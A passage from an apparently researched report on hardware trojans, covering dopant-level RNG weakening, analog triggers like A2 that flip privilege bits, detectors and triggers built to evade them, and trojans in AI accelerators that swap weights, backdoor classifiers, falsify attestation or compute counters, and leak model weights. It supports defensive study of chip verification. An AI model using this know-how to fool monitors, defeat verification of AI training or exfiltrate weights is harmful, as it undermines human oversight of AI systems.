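2. In the lower transistor, they put p-type dopant under the source's metal contact. The contact then connects to the well instead of the source, which cuts the path to ground.

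The opposite changes give a permanent 0. An attacker can also dope a smaller area to weaken a transistor without disabling it. In every case, the foundry changes only the dopant masks, so the wires, gates and wells stay in place.

Companies already use similar doping tricks to hide their circuits from copyists. In *Diffusion Programmable Device*, Shiozaki, Hori and Fujino (2014) made a test chip in which doping alone determines whether a small circuit computes AND, OR, XOR or XNOR, and confirmed that it worked. They wanted to protect designs, but their chip also shows that a foundry can set logic this way in real silicon. The chip used an old process with flat transistors, so the result may not carry over to current AI accelerators, which have fin-shaped transistors that foundries dope differently.

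### From 128 unpredictable bits to 32

Becker and colleagues based their first target on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, because Intel had published the generator's design and test procedure. The generator's entropy source, a noisy circuit, produces random bits, and a second stage turns them into seeds. The last stage, the rate matcher, uses the seeds to produce 128-bit random numbers.

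The rate matcher has two 128-bit registers, K and c. It produces a random number by adding 1 to c and encrypting the result with AES, a standard cipher, using K as the key. Two more encryptions then supply new values for K and c. The generator also mixes in a fresh seed after every number when demand is low, and after at most 512 numbers otherwise.

The trojan holds all 128 bits of K constant, and all but n bits of c. The attacker knows the constants, having chosen them, and can list every number the generator can produce by encrypting each combination of the remaining n bits. With n = 32, there are 2^32 combinations, or about 4.3 billion, which a computer can try in about 4.3 seconds at a billion guesses a second. At that rate, trying all 2^128 values from an unaltered generator would take about 10^22 years.

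Each register bit sits in a flip-flop, a one-bit memory cell with 32 transistors in the cell library the researchers used. Fixing the flip-flop's output requires altering four of them. For n = 32, the attacker fixes 224 flip-flops by altering 896 transistors. The other 28 transistors in each flip-flop keep switching as before, so power consumption falls only slightly.

NIST publishes a suite of statistical tests for random numbers. The tests check for patterns in a stream of bits, such as too many 1s or runs that are too long, but they don't measure how many different numbers a generator can produce. AES outputs look unrelated even when the inputs differ in a single bit, so they show no such patterns. The altered generator passed every test when Becker and colleagues ran the suite on it with n = 32.

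A tester could estimate how many different numbers the generator can produce by searching its output for repeats. If only 2^32 numbers are possible, there is an even chance of a repeat within about 77,000 outputs, compared with about 2 × 10^19 for an unaltered generator. A tester who collected 300,000 outputs, less than five megabytes, would almost certainly find a repeat. The attacker can make repeats rarer by leaving more bits free, but the attacker's search then grows much faster than the tester's. This check requires access to the generator's raw output, but a root of trust may use its random numbers only internally.

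### How the trojan passes the self-test

Intel's design tests itself at every power-up. It replaces the entropy source with a fixed, known stream of bits and runs the later stages on it. It then compresses the last four outputs, 512 bits in total, into a 32-bit checksum and compares this with a value wired into the chip. If they match, it reconnects the entropy source and checks the quality of the random bits.

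The generator has no other functional test. Intel left out the usual test connections because an attacker could use them to read the generator's secret state. With those connections, a tester could have written a 0 and a 1 into each flip-flop and read them back, which would immediately reveal any stuck flip-flop.

Many different outputs share each checksum, so a faulty circuit can produce the right checksum by chance. Engineers call this aliasing, and for a 32-bit checksum its probability is 1 in 2^32, which is low enough for accidental faults. The designer of a trojan, however, knows the test stream and can simulate the test with different sets of constants until the checksum matches. Becker and colleagues say this takes 2^31 tries on average. If the tries are independent, the average is 2^32, but a computer can manage either number. The trojan then passes the self-test, which still catches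 ordinary defects. An attacker could instead alter the self-test so that every chip passes, but a test that never finds a defect would look suspicious.

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a four-bit generator and a four-bit checksum. After eight test patterns, the correct circuit gives the checksum 0101. With one of its four flip-flops stuck at 0, the circuit gives several wrong outputs but still ends with the checksum 0101.

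Two proposed defences keep the test patterns unknown until the chip exists. In the first, the user or a trusted third party programs the finished chip with a key that determines the test patterns, and with the checksum that the test should produce. In the second, a remote computer sends each chip new starting values for every test and checks the answer, which adds network traffic.

The foundry has to choose its constants when it makes the masks, so under either scheme an altered generator would have only a 1 in 2^32 chance of passing a given test. The remote version is also harder to defeat by altering the self-test, because the chip no longer checks its own answers. But whoever chooses the test patterns must be independent of the foundry. If the chip's manufacturer is also a suspect, the verifier would have to choose the patterns and would need an accurate model of the circuit to calculate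 the right answers.

Becker and colleagues drew the altered flip-flop using a freely available 45-nanometre cell library, but they did not make a chip with this trojan. They worked with a design derived from Intel's, not Intel's actual circuit, and their result is not evidence that Intel's processors contain a trojan. In his 2013 conference slides, Becker says that the limiting factor in practice is probably learning the design and how the manufacturer tests it. Intel had published much of this, while the internals of NVIDIA's GPUs are closed. A foundry has the layout file, but it would still have to find the right flip-flops.

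### What predictable numbers do to keys and signatures

If a chip generates its own device key with the altered generator, the foundry can find the key without opening the chip. It computes the public key for each possible private key and looks for a match with the one in the chip's certificate. Computing a public key is slower than an AES encryption, so the search takes longer than 4.3 seconds. But every chip made with the same masks has the same constants, so the foundry can check one list of candidates against all their certificates.

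A key longer than 128 bits needs more than one output from the generator. If the generator reseeds between two outputs, the foundry has 2^64 combinations to try, which would take one computer about 585 years at a billion a second. If demand is high and the generator doesn't reseed, the first output determines the second, and the foundry again has only 2^32 possibilities to try.

The manufacturer might notice duplicate keys. If a million chips each drew a key from the same 2^32 possibilities, about 116 pairs would share a key, and a check for duplicates before certification would find them. With n = 50 instead of 32, the expected number of pairs falls below 0.001, and a patient attacker could still try every candidate in about 13 days at a billion a second.

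Loading a key generated elsewhere avoids this problem, but signatures can still reveal the key. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signer needs a new secret number k for every signature. It publishes two values, r and s. It computes r from k, and then

s = (h + r × d) / k

where h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. The arithmetic is modulo a large public number. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

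d = (s × k − h) / r

For example, with the invented values d = 5, k = 3, r = 7 and h = 4, s = (4 + 35) / 3 = 13. An attacker who sees r, s and h and knows that k is 3 can calculate the private key, d = (39 − 4) / 7 = 5.

If k comes from the altered generator, the foundry can try each possible value until one produces the published r, and then recover the private key from that single signature. If an NVIDIA GPU took its k from such a generator when it signed the certificate for its attestation key, the foundry could recover the device key from that certificate. Outsiders could also find the private key if the same k occurred in two signatures, because they could calculate k from the published values. A chip can avoid these risks by deriving k from the private key and the message with a hash function, so that it needs no random number.

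Even if nobody has copied the key of a chip with the altered generator when it leaves the factory, the foundry can therefore work out the key later from public information.

### A cipher circuit that leaks its key

The second trojan changes only power consumption. A circuit that encrypts data draws slightly different amounts of power for different values, and an attacker who measures this over many encryptions can often work out the key. Such a physical trace of computation is called a side channel. Becker and colleagues chose a component of AES built in a logic style meant to hide this side channel. The circuit computes each signal together with its opposite, resets both between clock cycles, and randomly switches which wire carries the true value.

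They altered two cells inside one gate of this circuit. For one input pattern, each altered cell connects the supply voltage to ground. The transistors on the supply side are too weak to change the output, so the cell still gives the right answer but wastes power. According to the slides, the energy use of the whole gate rises to about 120 femtojoules when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, regardless of the random switching, and stays near 60 for all other inputs.

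In simulated power measurements, an attacker who knew about this pattern could clearly pick out the correct key, with a correlation of up to 0.997. The common side-channel attacks that the researchers tried worked no better on the modified circuit than on the original. Every output is correct, so no functional test can find the trojan, not even a self-test with secret patterns. The simulations covered only one component. On a real accelerator, the attacker would have to find the signal among the power consumption of everything else on the die.

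The attacker also has to measure the chip while it uses the key. The attack would suit an owner of accelerators who has an accomplice at the foundry and wants to copy device keys without ruining any chips. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (Ghandali, Moos and colleagues, 2020) later described a trojan that makes a protected cipher leak only after someone triggers it.

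### Making dopants visible

Becker and colleagues expected both trojans to escape detection under a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which images a chip's layers as a technician removes them. These images reliably show wires and the outlines of transistors, but usually not the dopants. They conceded that special equipment might identify the dopant type, but thought it impractical to check millions of small transistors this way. Their conference paper calls the changes "practically invisible", and the 2014 journal version softens this to "very close to invisible".

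Later that year, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that an ordinary scanning electron microscope could reveal doping changes. They used passive voltage contrast, a method engineers developed to find faults in chips. The microscope fires electrons at the sample, knocking other electrons out of it. At suitable beam energies, more electrons leave than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged and pulls some back before they reach the detector, which makes that area darker in the image.

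A metal contact can draw replacement electrons from the silicon below. A contact that touches a large conducting region stays close to neutral and looks bright, while one that touches a small region charges up and looks dark. The size of the region depends on the dopant and the well, because current cannot cross freely between p-type and n-type silicon. Contacts of the same shape therefore differ in brightness when the doping beneath them differs.

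Sugawara and colleagues examined a 180-nanometre chip containing Shiozaki and colleagues' doping-programmed cells, in ten configurations with ten copies of each. They polished the chip down to its contact layer. The cells looked almost identical under an optical microscope, but a scanning electron microscope distinguished all four combinations of dopant and well.

The method needs many images. Sugawara and colleagues needed four times the magnification to tell all four combinations apart, so they estimate that the contact layer takes up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. They calculate 77 images at the lower magnification for an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates on the same process, which would mean about 1,200 at the higher one. They also knew which cells to examine, whereas an inspector of an accelerator would have to find the random number generator first or image the whole die.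 Imaging the whole die is a much larger task even without the contact layer. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) also calls the method slow for circuits with millions of transistors.

The experiment disproves the claim that dopants are invisible to an SEM, but some later work repeats it. In *CRESS*, Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) write that an SEM cannot detect the change, then list passive voltage contrast as a countermeasure. Failure analysts are still improving the technique. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a machine that removes layers and takes images without exposing the sample to air, which would contaminate its surface.

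Other methods have less evidence behind them. Silicon reflects laser light differently depending on its doping. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) suggests using this to find altered transistors, but could not test the idea on a dopant trojan. *LAT-UP* (Parvin, Goli and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea further and reports results on a RISC-V processor with trojans. Its method compares the chip with its design, so it does not need a golden chip (one known to be free of trojans). *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) proposes looking for changes of dopant dose in the foundry's own process measurements. These could reveal a change across a whole wafer, but swapping the dopants of 896 transistors would barely affect them, and a dishonest foundry could falsify its records.

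### Little room for a trigger

Becker's generator is weak from the moment it powers up, in every chip made with the altered masks. It has no trigger because holding a few outputs constant adds no circuit that could detect a signal. The attacker therefore has no extra gates to hide, but an inspector always tests the same circuit that the owner uses.

Later designs use small changes to transistors to create a limited kind of trigger. Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014), in *Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*, altered doping so that a cipher circuit makes errors with a probability of 0.001 when the supply voltage drops by 20%. An attacker can use these errors to attack the cipher. Ghandali, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *A Design Methodology*, slowed certain paths through a multiplier so that it gives wrong results for rare pairs of inputs, and showed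 how to use these results against a method for agreeing on encryption keys. The first trigger requires control of the chip's power supply, which an owner has, while the second can work through chosen inputs. Both payloads are occasional wrong results, so the attacker still needs a way to turn errors into a key, and neither design lets unapproved firmware run.

Hepp and colleagues give Becker's leaking cipher trojan a severity of 4.16 out of 10, using weights derived from interviews with experts. It scores 7.4 for impact but only 4.0 for ease of attack, because the attacker needs a foundry, partial knowledge of the circuit and specialised equipment. Reading keys out of unprotected memory scores 7.36 overall on the same scale, and an owner who can do that has little use for a dopant trojan. The need for foundry access lowers the trojan's score, but a state that controls the foundry already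 has that access and may prefer a change that works on every chip it ships.

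## How can a few added or analog components open a back door?

A foundry that changes only the doping has little scope to build a trigger, but by adding a few transistors it can build one that ordinary programs hardly ever set off and a specially written program sets off within a microsecond. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) made a working processor with such a trojan. Its payload flips the privilege bit, which determines whether the current program has full control or only restricted access.

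The attack starts from the finished layout file. The attacker cannot enlarge the chip or move its existing parts, but every layout has gaps because the wires between cells need room. Cells usually occupy 60 to 70% of the area, and design software fills the rest with filler cells that the attacker can remove without harming the chip. The chip that Yang and colleagues attacked was 80% full and still had enough space for the attack.

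### How A2's trigger works

The trigger detects rapid switching on a wire that ordinary programs rarely use. A digital circuit could count the switches, but the digital version that Yang and colleagues designed needed 91 standard cells. Their analog version uses two capacitors, which store electric charge, and a few transistors. It takes up about as much space as one flip-flop and works as follows:

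1. While the chosen wire is at 0, the smaller capacitor, Cunit, charges to the supply voltage, VDD.
2. When the wire changes to 1, Cunit disconnects from the supply and connects to the larger capacitor, Cmain. Charge flows between them until their voltages are equal.
3. When the wire returns to 0, the capacitors separate and Cunit recharges.
4. Charge leaks out of Cmain all the time. If the wire switches only now and then, the voltage on Cmain falls back towards zero. If it switches fast enough, the voltage climbs.
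5. When the voltage passes a threshold, a detector circuit changes its output, and one added gate forces the privilege bit to its new value.

The added gate sits on the line that sets the flip-flop to a known value when the chip resets. Signals on this line do not have to arrive at a precise moment, so the extra gate does not disrupt the chip's timing.

Each switch from 0 to 1 raises the voltage on Cmain by

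ΔV = Cunit × (VDD − V0) / (Cunit + Cmain)

where V0 is the voltage on Cmain just before the switch. Suppose that Cmain is ten times as large as Cunit and nothing leaks. Each switch then closes one eleventh of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. The first adds 9.1% of VDD and the second 8.3%, and after n switches the voltage is

V = VDD × (1 − (10/11)^n)

This gives 48.7% of VDD after seven switches and 53.3% after eight, so a detector with its threshold at half the supply voltage would respond to the eighth.

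Leakage raises the number of switches needed and sets a minimum switching rate. If the wire switches too slowly, Cmain loses as much charge between switches as it gains from each one, and the voltage stops rising before it reaches the threshold. *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design* (Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris, 2019) simulated the circuit with the same ten-to-one ratio in a 15-nanometre process with fin-shaped transistors. The circuit needed 665 nanoseconds of switching at 26.3 MHz, or about 17 switches.

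### Tests on ten chips

Yang and colleagues put the trojan into the OR1200, an open-source 32-bit processor, and had the chip made in a 65-nanometre process. In simulation, about 3% of the processor's wires hardly ever switched during an ordinary program. As the trigger, they chose the wire that signals a division by zero. Few programs divide by zero repeatedly, but an attacker's program can do it 500 times in a loop. On the OR1200 a division by zero only sets a flag, so the operating system gets no warning. The program then reads a register that looks empty to unprivileged code, and if the register shows a value, the attack has worked.

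A second trojan on the same chip activates only when both of its triggers fire, which makes accidental activation less likely. One trigger responds to signed division and the other to unsigned division, so the attacker's program alternates between the two operations.

Both trojans worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. The smaller trigger fired after an average of 7.4 switches at 120 MHz and 11.6 at 10.9 MHz, though at the lower rate it could not fire on two of the ten chips. The larger trigger uses transistors with thicker insulation, which leak less. It needed between 11.6 and 13.5 switches on average, even at rates as low as 1.9 MHz. Once the switching stopped, the smaller trigger stayed on for about 1 microsecond and the larger for about 5.

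The researchers varied the supply voltage from 0.8 to 1.2 volts, which changed how many times the wire had to switch and the minimum rate. Temperature mattered more, because hot transistors leak more, so the wire has to switch faster. An attacker could use this to make a trojan that works only in the cold. Accelerators run hot, so an attacker targeting one would have to design for heavy leakage.

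The smaller trigger measures about 6.4 by 2 micrometres, or roughly 0.0006% of the chip's area. In simulation it used at most 0.5 microwatts, while the processor drew 6 to 24 milliwatts depending on the program. It delayed the tapped wire by about a picosecond, or about 0.03% of a clock cycle.

Five ordinary programs from MiBench, a collection of 31 test programs for small processors, set off neither trojan when run at the same six temperatures. That is a narrow sample, and a data-centre GPU runs far more varied work. Yang and colleagues expect larger processors to offer more suitable wires, but also a new difficulty. Several units can do the same calculation, so the attacker may have to tap all of them or accept that the trigger sometimes fails. The researchers did not test either prediction.

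### Detectors and the triggers that evade them

Yang and colleagues argued that the best defence would be a circuit that monitors the chip while it runs. Hou, He and colleagues built one in *R2D2* (2018). Their circuit counts how often a guarded wire switches, resetting to zero every 256 clock cycles. If the count reaches 64, the circuit interrupts the processor so that privileged software can check for tampering.

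Hou and colleagues put this detector and an A2-style trojan on one chip with an ARM-compatible processor. In simulation, the trojan needed its trigger signal to switch 180 times before it fired, and the detector raised the alarm before then. They also had the chip made in a 130-nanometre process and report that both circuits worked. The detector guarded one wire and took up about 0.004% of the chip.

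The trojan in this test was easy to detect. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018), the journal version, gives a formula for the detection rate. With a threshold of 64, the detector always catches a trojan that needs 128 switches or more and never catches one that needs 64 or fewer. The triggers that Yang and colleagues made need only about 7 to 14, so an attacker's program could set off the trojan and stop long before the alarm. Switching slowly could also evade the detector. The larger A2 trigger still fired at 1.9 MHz on a chip with a 240 MHz clock, which is only about two switches per window.

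Software can lower the threshold or lengthen the window after the chip is made. Hou and colleagues think the defender has the advantage. Guarded wires barely switch in normal use, and a false alarm leads only to a brief check. The detector's counter is also exact, while the behaviour of the trojan's capacitor varies from chip to chip. But the defender still has to guard the right wire. If 3% of the wires in a million-wire block are nearly idle, the attacker has 30,000 to choose from.

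R2D2 must also be built into the design, and the chip's own privileged software sets the threshold and responds to the alarm. It can protect an honest designer from a foundry, but it does little for a foreign government that distrusts the designer.

Deng, Wang and Guo (2020), in *Novel Design Strategy Towards A2 Trojan Detection based on Built-In Acceleration Structure*, try to trigger the trojan while the chip is still being tested. They add small oscillators that make suspicious wires switch rapidly. If one of these wires feeds a hidden capacitor, the capacitor charges and the payload corrupts a result that the tester can check. They report that this takes less power and area than a permanent monitor.

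Gupta, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *DELTA*, designed a trigger to defeat both defences. An added circuit turns each tick of the chip's clock into a short pulse that charges the capacitor, but only while a chosen wire stays at 1. In their example, the attacker's program has to hold the wire there for just under 400 nanoseconds, or 40 clock cycles. The wire switches only once, so counting its switches, as R2D2 does, would not reveal the attack. The attacker can use almost any wire that software controls, as long as normal programs do not hold it at 1 for that long.

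Gupta and colleagues designed one version of DELTA for fast, leaky transistors and another for low-power ones. When they connected the trojan to the main clock, the built-in oscillators triggered the fast version, and so exposed it, in five of six simulated conditions. They did not expose the low-power version in any of the six, because an extra transistor empties its capacitor whenever the wire drops to 0, which an oscillating wire does constantly. The researchers say the same transistor would hide the fast version too. The oscillators also failed to expose either version when the trojan used the delayed clock that the test circuit supplies to the rest of the chip.

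DELTA needs 29 to 32 transistors, compared with 7 to 11 for A2's trigger, and the evidence for it is weaker. Its designers built their own version of the detector and tested everything in simulation, using models of a 16-nanometre process. For A2, simulation predicted the number of switches well but overestimated how long the larger trigger stays on by about a factor of four. Leakage determines that time, and the fast version of DELTA also depends on carefully balanced leakage currents.

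Another possible defence is to search the circuit diagram for A2's arrangement of capacitors. Bidmeshki and colleagues simulated five other arrangements that also work as triggers, and according to their analysis, a published search method would miss all five. One splits the large capacitor into several small ones, which defeats a search for unusually large capacitors. Another connects the small capacitors to different wires and switches them in turn, which might also keep each wire below R2D2's threshold. A method that traces how information flows through the circuit can find such triggers, but it may also flag harmless circuits.

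*SPICED* (2024) uses a large language model to look for A2-type trojans in analog designs, and *LATENT* (2025) uses one to insert analog trojans. However, searching a design before manufacture cannot find anything that the foundry adds afterwards. Some analog trojans also have no separate trigger circuit to find. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes small changes to a sensor's components that let the sensor pick up an attacker's high-frequency signal and convert it to a lower frequency, bypassing the sensor's defences.

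### A digital trojan added in 71 minutes

An attacker with enough space on the chip can avoid analog design. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) took the role of a foundry employee who has only the layout file and little time before production starts. They used the engineering change order, a standard function of commercial design software that lets designers correct a finished layout without redoing it. The software finds gaps for the new cells and connects them, leaving the original cells in place.

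One trojan leaks an encryption key through the chip's power consumption. It contains a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously. Two bits of the key set the oscillator's speed, so the four possible pairs of bits produce four levels of power consumption. When the cipher circuit finishes an encryption, the trojan starts stepping through the key two bits at a time, which takes 64 steps for a 128-bit key.

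The test chip, made in a 65-nanometre process, had four cipher circuits, each with a trojan. The researchers took 17 minutes to recover the network of cells from the layout, 48 minutes to estimate the circuit's speed and power, and 6 minutes to insert all four trojans. These times exclude the time an attacker would spend finding the cipher and its key in the layout.

The researchers then loaded a key that began with the bits 11100100 and read the four power levels in turn. This worked for every cipher circuit on all 25 chips. The fastest circuit had too little empty space nearby, so the software spread the trojan's cells out, and the gaps between levels shrank from a planned 200 microamperes to about 60. The levels were still easy to tell apart on any single chip.

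The conditions favored the attacker because only one cipher circuit was on at a time, the rest of the chip was nearly idle, and the researchers controlled the clock. On an accelerator that draws hundreds of watts, such small steps would disappear in the noise unless the attacker used a much larger oscillator or kept most of the die idle. If the attacker managed this and connected the trojan to the device key, the owner could copy the key without opening the chip.

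Designers could make such insertions harder by filling the gaps with working circuits. Perez and Pagliarini estimate that cells would have to cover more than 95% of the area and that this would increase leakage power by 40 to 50%. They doubt that chip companies would accept the increase. A2 needs so little room that almost no gaps could remain. Tests would also have to cover all the added circuits, because an attacker could replace any untested ones.

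### What the attacker must know and control

| Trojan | What the attacker must find in the layout | What the attacker must do with the finished chip | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | A wire that normal programs rarely switch, and the flip-flop that holds the privilege bit | Run an unprivileged program that switches the wire rapidly | Worked on ten chips |
| DELTA | A clock line, a wire that software controls, and a target for the payload | Run a program that holds the wire at 1 for long enough | Simulation only |
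| Key-leaking trojan | A cipher circuit, its key register and the signal that marks the end of an encryption | Measure the chip's power consumption after an encryption | Worked on 25 chips |

A foundry's layout file shows shapes but does not name the circuits. Standard software can turn the shapes back into a network of cells, which the attacker can then simulate. To find a wire for A2, the attacker simulates normal programs and looks for wires whose values stay constant. To find the privilege bit, the attacker simulates a program that changes privilege at known moments and looks for the flip-flop that changes at those moments. Yang and colleagues found theirs this way in a network without meaningful names. However, they had chosen an open-source processor and produced the layout themselves, so they knew much more about it than a foundry would know about a closed design.

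Perez and Pagliarini assume an attacker who knows less and only has to recognise one cipher circuit. AES is easy to spot because its layout is regular. They also cite later work that finds security-relevant parts from the layout alone. Chip size matters less for the insertion, since the software changes only a small area, but recovering and analysing the circuit takes longer on a large chip. An attacker could cut the relevant block out of the layout, work on it separately and put it back. Perez and Pagliarini did not try this, and they warn that a mistake could damage the design.

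With A2 or DELTA, an accomplice at the foundry only has to give the chip's owner a short program, whereas with a key-leaking trojan, the owner needs measuring equipment and physical access to the chip.

### A flipped privilege bit in a root of trust

The consequences for attestation are an inference, because Yang and colleagues attacked a general-purpose processor and did not test a root of trust. In a root of trust built around a processor, privileged firmware collects the hashes, puts them in the report and has it signed. The privilege bit keeps other code away from these steps. An attacker whose code could flip the bit would have several ways to cheat:

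- Replace the firmware after the chip has measured it. The report would still contain the hashes of the approved version.
- Overwrite the stored hashes with values from the manufacturer's reference list.
- Have the chip sign a report that the attacker wrote, or copy the signing key if privileged software can read it.

In each case the verifier would receive the same report an honest chip would send, so reports from any chip made with the altered masks would be worthless as evidence of what that chip is running.

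The hardest part of using A2 against a root of trust would probably be setting off the trigger. Yang and colleagues could run any unprivileged program on the OR1200, but a root of trust typically runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The attacker would need a wire that responds to outside messages, such as one that switches whenever the firmware rejects part of a badly formed request. The wire would also have to switch in quick succession, because A2's capacitor drains within microseconds. Yang and colleagues expect less direct triggers to work, for example through JavaScript on a web page, but they did not build one.

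A design could limit the damage by keeping the key in a separate circuit that privileged software can use but not read, and by locking the hashes until the next restart. A flipped privilege bit would then neither reveal the key nor change the hashes, although the attacker might still be able to replace firmware after it has been measured. But the lock is also a stored bit, so if its flip-flop has a set or reset line, the foundry could aim the same payload at the lock.

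In the closest demonstration, Dorschel and colleagues built a back door into the Ibex processor by swapping look-alike cells. To do the same to an H100, a foundry would first have to work out which of the GPU's processors produces the attestation reports.

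## Have implants been found in AI accelerators or in chips on the market?

No public report confirms that a foundry put a trojan into a chip that reached customers. Researchers have built working trojans for small AI accelerators, mostly on programmable chips. Of the four best-known allegations about products on the market, two concern hidden access keys that researchers found and used. In both cases, the evidence points to the chip's designer, not its foundry.

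### Tampering with a model inside the accelerator

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. An accelerator fetches the weights from memory, multiplies them by the input data and returns the results. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps.

In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built a trojan that replaces some of a model's weights as an AI accelerator loads them. They put it in a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a type of programmable logic chip. The accelerator cannot hold a whole model at once, so it fetches the weights in batches. The trojan compares each batch's memory address with a stored list and, if it finds a match, swaps in the attacker's weights before the multiplication starts. With 30 weights replaced, a model that recognised road signs usually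 read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign if the picture contained a certain patch. Its accuracy on pictures without the patch stayed at about 94%.

The attacker cannot know when a chip is made which models it will run, so this trojan stays inactive until someone loads the replacement weights. Warnecke and colleagues loaded them by reconfiguring the FPGA. A chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden update channel, and they did not build one. They argue that the attack transfers easily to fixed chips such as Google's TPU, whose architecture is similar, but they did not test it on such a chip.

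This trojan would also defeat a check on which model an accelerator is running. The model in memory is unaltered, so its hash is correct, but the chip computes with different weights.

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained model into an accelerator design for an FPGA. The altered compiler adds a trojan to the last layer, with a counter that determines when it starts changing the results. In the most severe version, the trojan adds a large number to the score of one class from the fifth image onward. The model then gives the same answer for every image, which is right about one time in ten because there are ten classes. FINN's own check misses this because it runs a single input and resets the design each time. Anyone who ran a few dozen images in a row would notice, but an attacker could set the trojan to start much later.

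*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the attack between the model and the chip. The attack alters up to three of the model's neurons, the units that each compute one intermediate value, to produce unusually high values when a small patch appears in the image. The model alone still classifies such images correctly, so a scan of the model finds nothing wrong. The trojan in the chip checks a few bits of those values and, when the values are high enough, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

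### Arithmetic that wears out early

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that adds no gates. A multiplier contains many full adders, small circuits that each add three bits. The order of the three bits doesn't affect the sum, but each input wire leads to different transistors. One type of transistor slowly degrades while its input is 0. An attacker can make the multiplier's slowest path age faster by swapping two wires so that the bit that is more often 0 reaches a transistor of this type on that path.

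The attacker chooses the wires by simulating all six input orders for each adder on the slowest path and keeping the order that adds the most delay. The finished chip passes its tests because every sum is correct and arrives in time. Years later, some multiplications take longer than the clock allows and give wrong results.

Designers leave a safety margin for ageing, and the researchers assumed one that covers four years of normal wear. After four years with every adder rewired, 16% of all possible inputs to an 8-bit multiplier took longer than the margin allowed, as did 35% of those to a 16-bit multiplier. When only the slowest path of the 8-bit multiplier was rewired, the figure was 3%. These results come from simulations of a 22-nanometre process, which is older than those used for current data-centre GPUs. An operator could probably restore correct results by lowering the clock speed,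 but would lose performance.

*Tiny Changes, Big Drops* (2026) describes six trojans that gradually degrade a small image model by changing its most sensitive weights. Ahmed and colleagues also cite *Stealthy Hardware Trojans in AI Accelerators* (2026), in which Dharavath and colleagues attack systolic arrays (grids of multiply-and-add units) and accelerators for transformers (the type of model behind chatbots). According to Ahmed and colleagues, recent attacks of this kind cause severe accuracy loss with very little added hardware.

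| Attack | Platform | Size of change | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Commercial accelerator design on an FPGA | 0.24% more circuitry | Misreads 78% of stop signs that carry the patch |
| *FINN-Tro* | Two small accelerators on an FPGA | Up to 6.7% more logic cells | Accuracy falls from 93% to 10% on digits and from 84% to 10% on objects |
| *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* | Small accelerator on an FPGA | About 0.3% more logic cells | Accuracy falls to as low as 15.2% |
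| *HAMLOCK* | Circuit design, with size estimated for a 45-nanometre process | As little as 0.01% more area | Misclassifies nearly all images that carry the patch |
| Heidary and Joardar | Simulation of a 22-nanometre process | Rewired inputs only | After four years, average accuracy loss of 51% for image models, 26% for a graph model and 14% for a transformer |

### How far these designs are from a data-centre GPU

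None of the attacks in the table involved a specially fabricated chip, and none targeted a GPU. The Xilinx accelerator used about 37,000 lookup tables (the basic logic cells of an FPGA), and the smaller of the two FINN designs used about 14,000. For comparison, Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors.

A trojan would be easier to hide in a GPU because of the chip's size. The circuit that Warnecke and colleagues added would take up a far smaller fraction of a GPU than of their accelerator. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) note that industrial chips often contain up to millions of internal connections, while the public designs used to test trojan detectors are much smaller. They generated trojan-like patterns in large designs, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The patterns do not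 change what the circuit does for its user, so the study tested detectors and did not demonstrate a working attack on a large chip.

The attacker would find it harder to hit the right target, though. A trojan that recognises weights by their memory address may fail if the software puts them at a different address on the next run, and a large model is spread over many GPUs. Amgain and colleagues exclude commercial GPUs because their study is about custom chips for small devices. On an accelerator that runs many models, their attack also needs a compiler that sends the altered neurons to the altered circuits. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* points out that they tested only image classifiers, although the same kinds of accelerator now run language models.

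The ageing attack may transfer more easily. A GPU repeats the same multiplier many times, so changing one block of the layout could affect the whole die. The attacker also needs no knowledge of the models. Heidary and Joardar say the attack applies to GPUs, but they simulated only multipliers for a systolic array.

### Payloads that would defeat verification

Most of these trojans harm the accelerator's owner by making the model give wrong answers. Researchers have paid less attention to trojans that would help an owner break a limit on AI training, which would need to leave the model's answers correct while falsifying the chip's report.

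An agreement might require each accelerator to count the multiplications it performs. An attacker could add a gate to the line that advances the counter, so that the count stops while a trigger is on. None of the accelerator trojans above does this, but the payload would be simpler than any of theirs. The attacker would still need to find the counter in the layout and supply a trigger.

A payload that leaks weights is closer to existing work. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) put a trojan into a Wi-Fi transmitter. Every Wi-Fi frame opens with a fixed signal that helps the receiver synchronise. The trojan sends one byte of the model with each frame by matching the byte's eight bits to eight frequencies in this signal and weakening a frequency by 15% if its bit is 1. An ordinary receiver showed no increase in errors,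 while a modified receiver within range could read the bytes. If the signal is weak, the attacker records the model several times and keeps the most common value of each bit. Nine recordings were enough to recover every test model.

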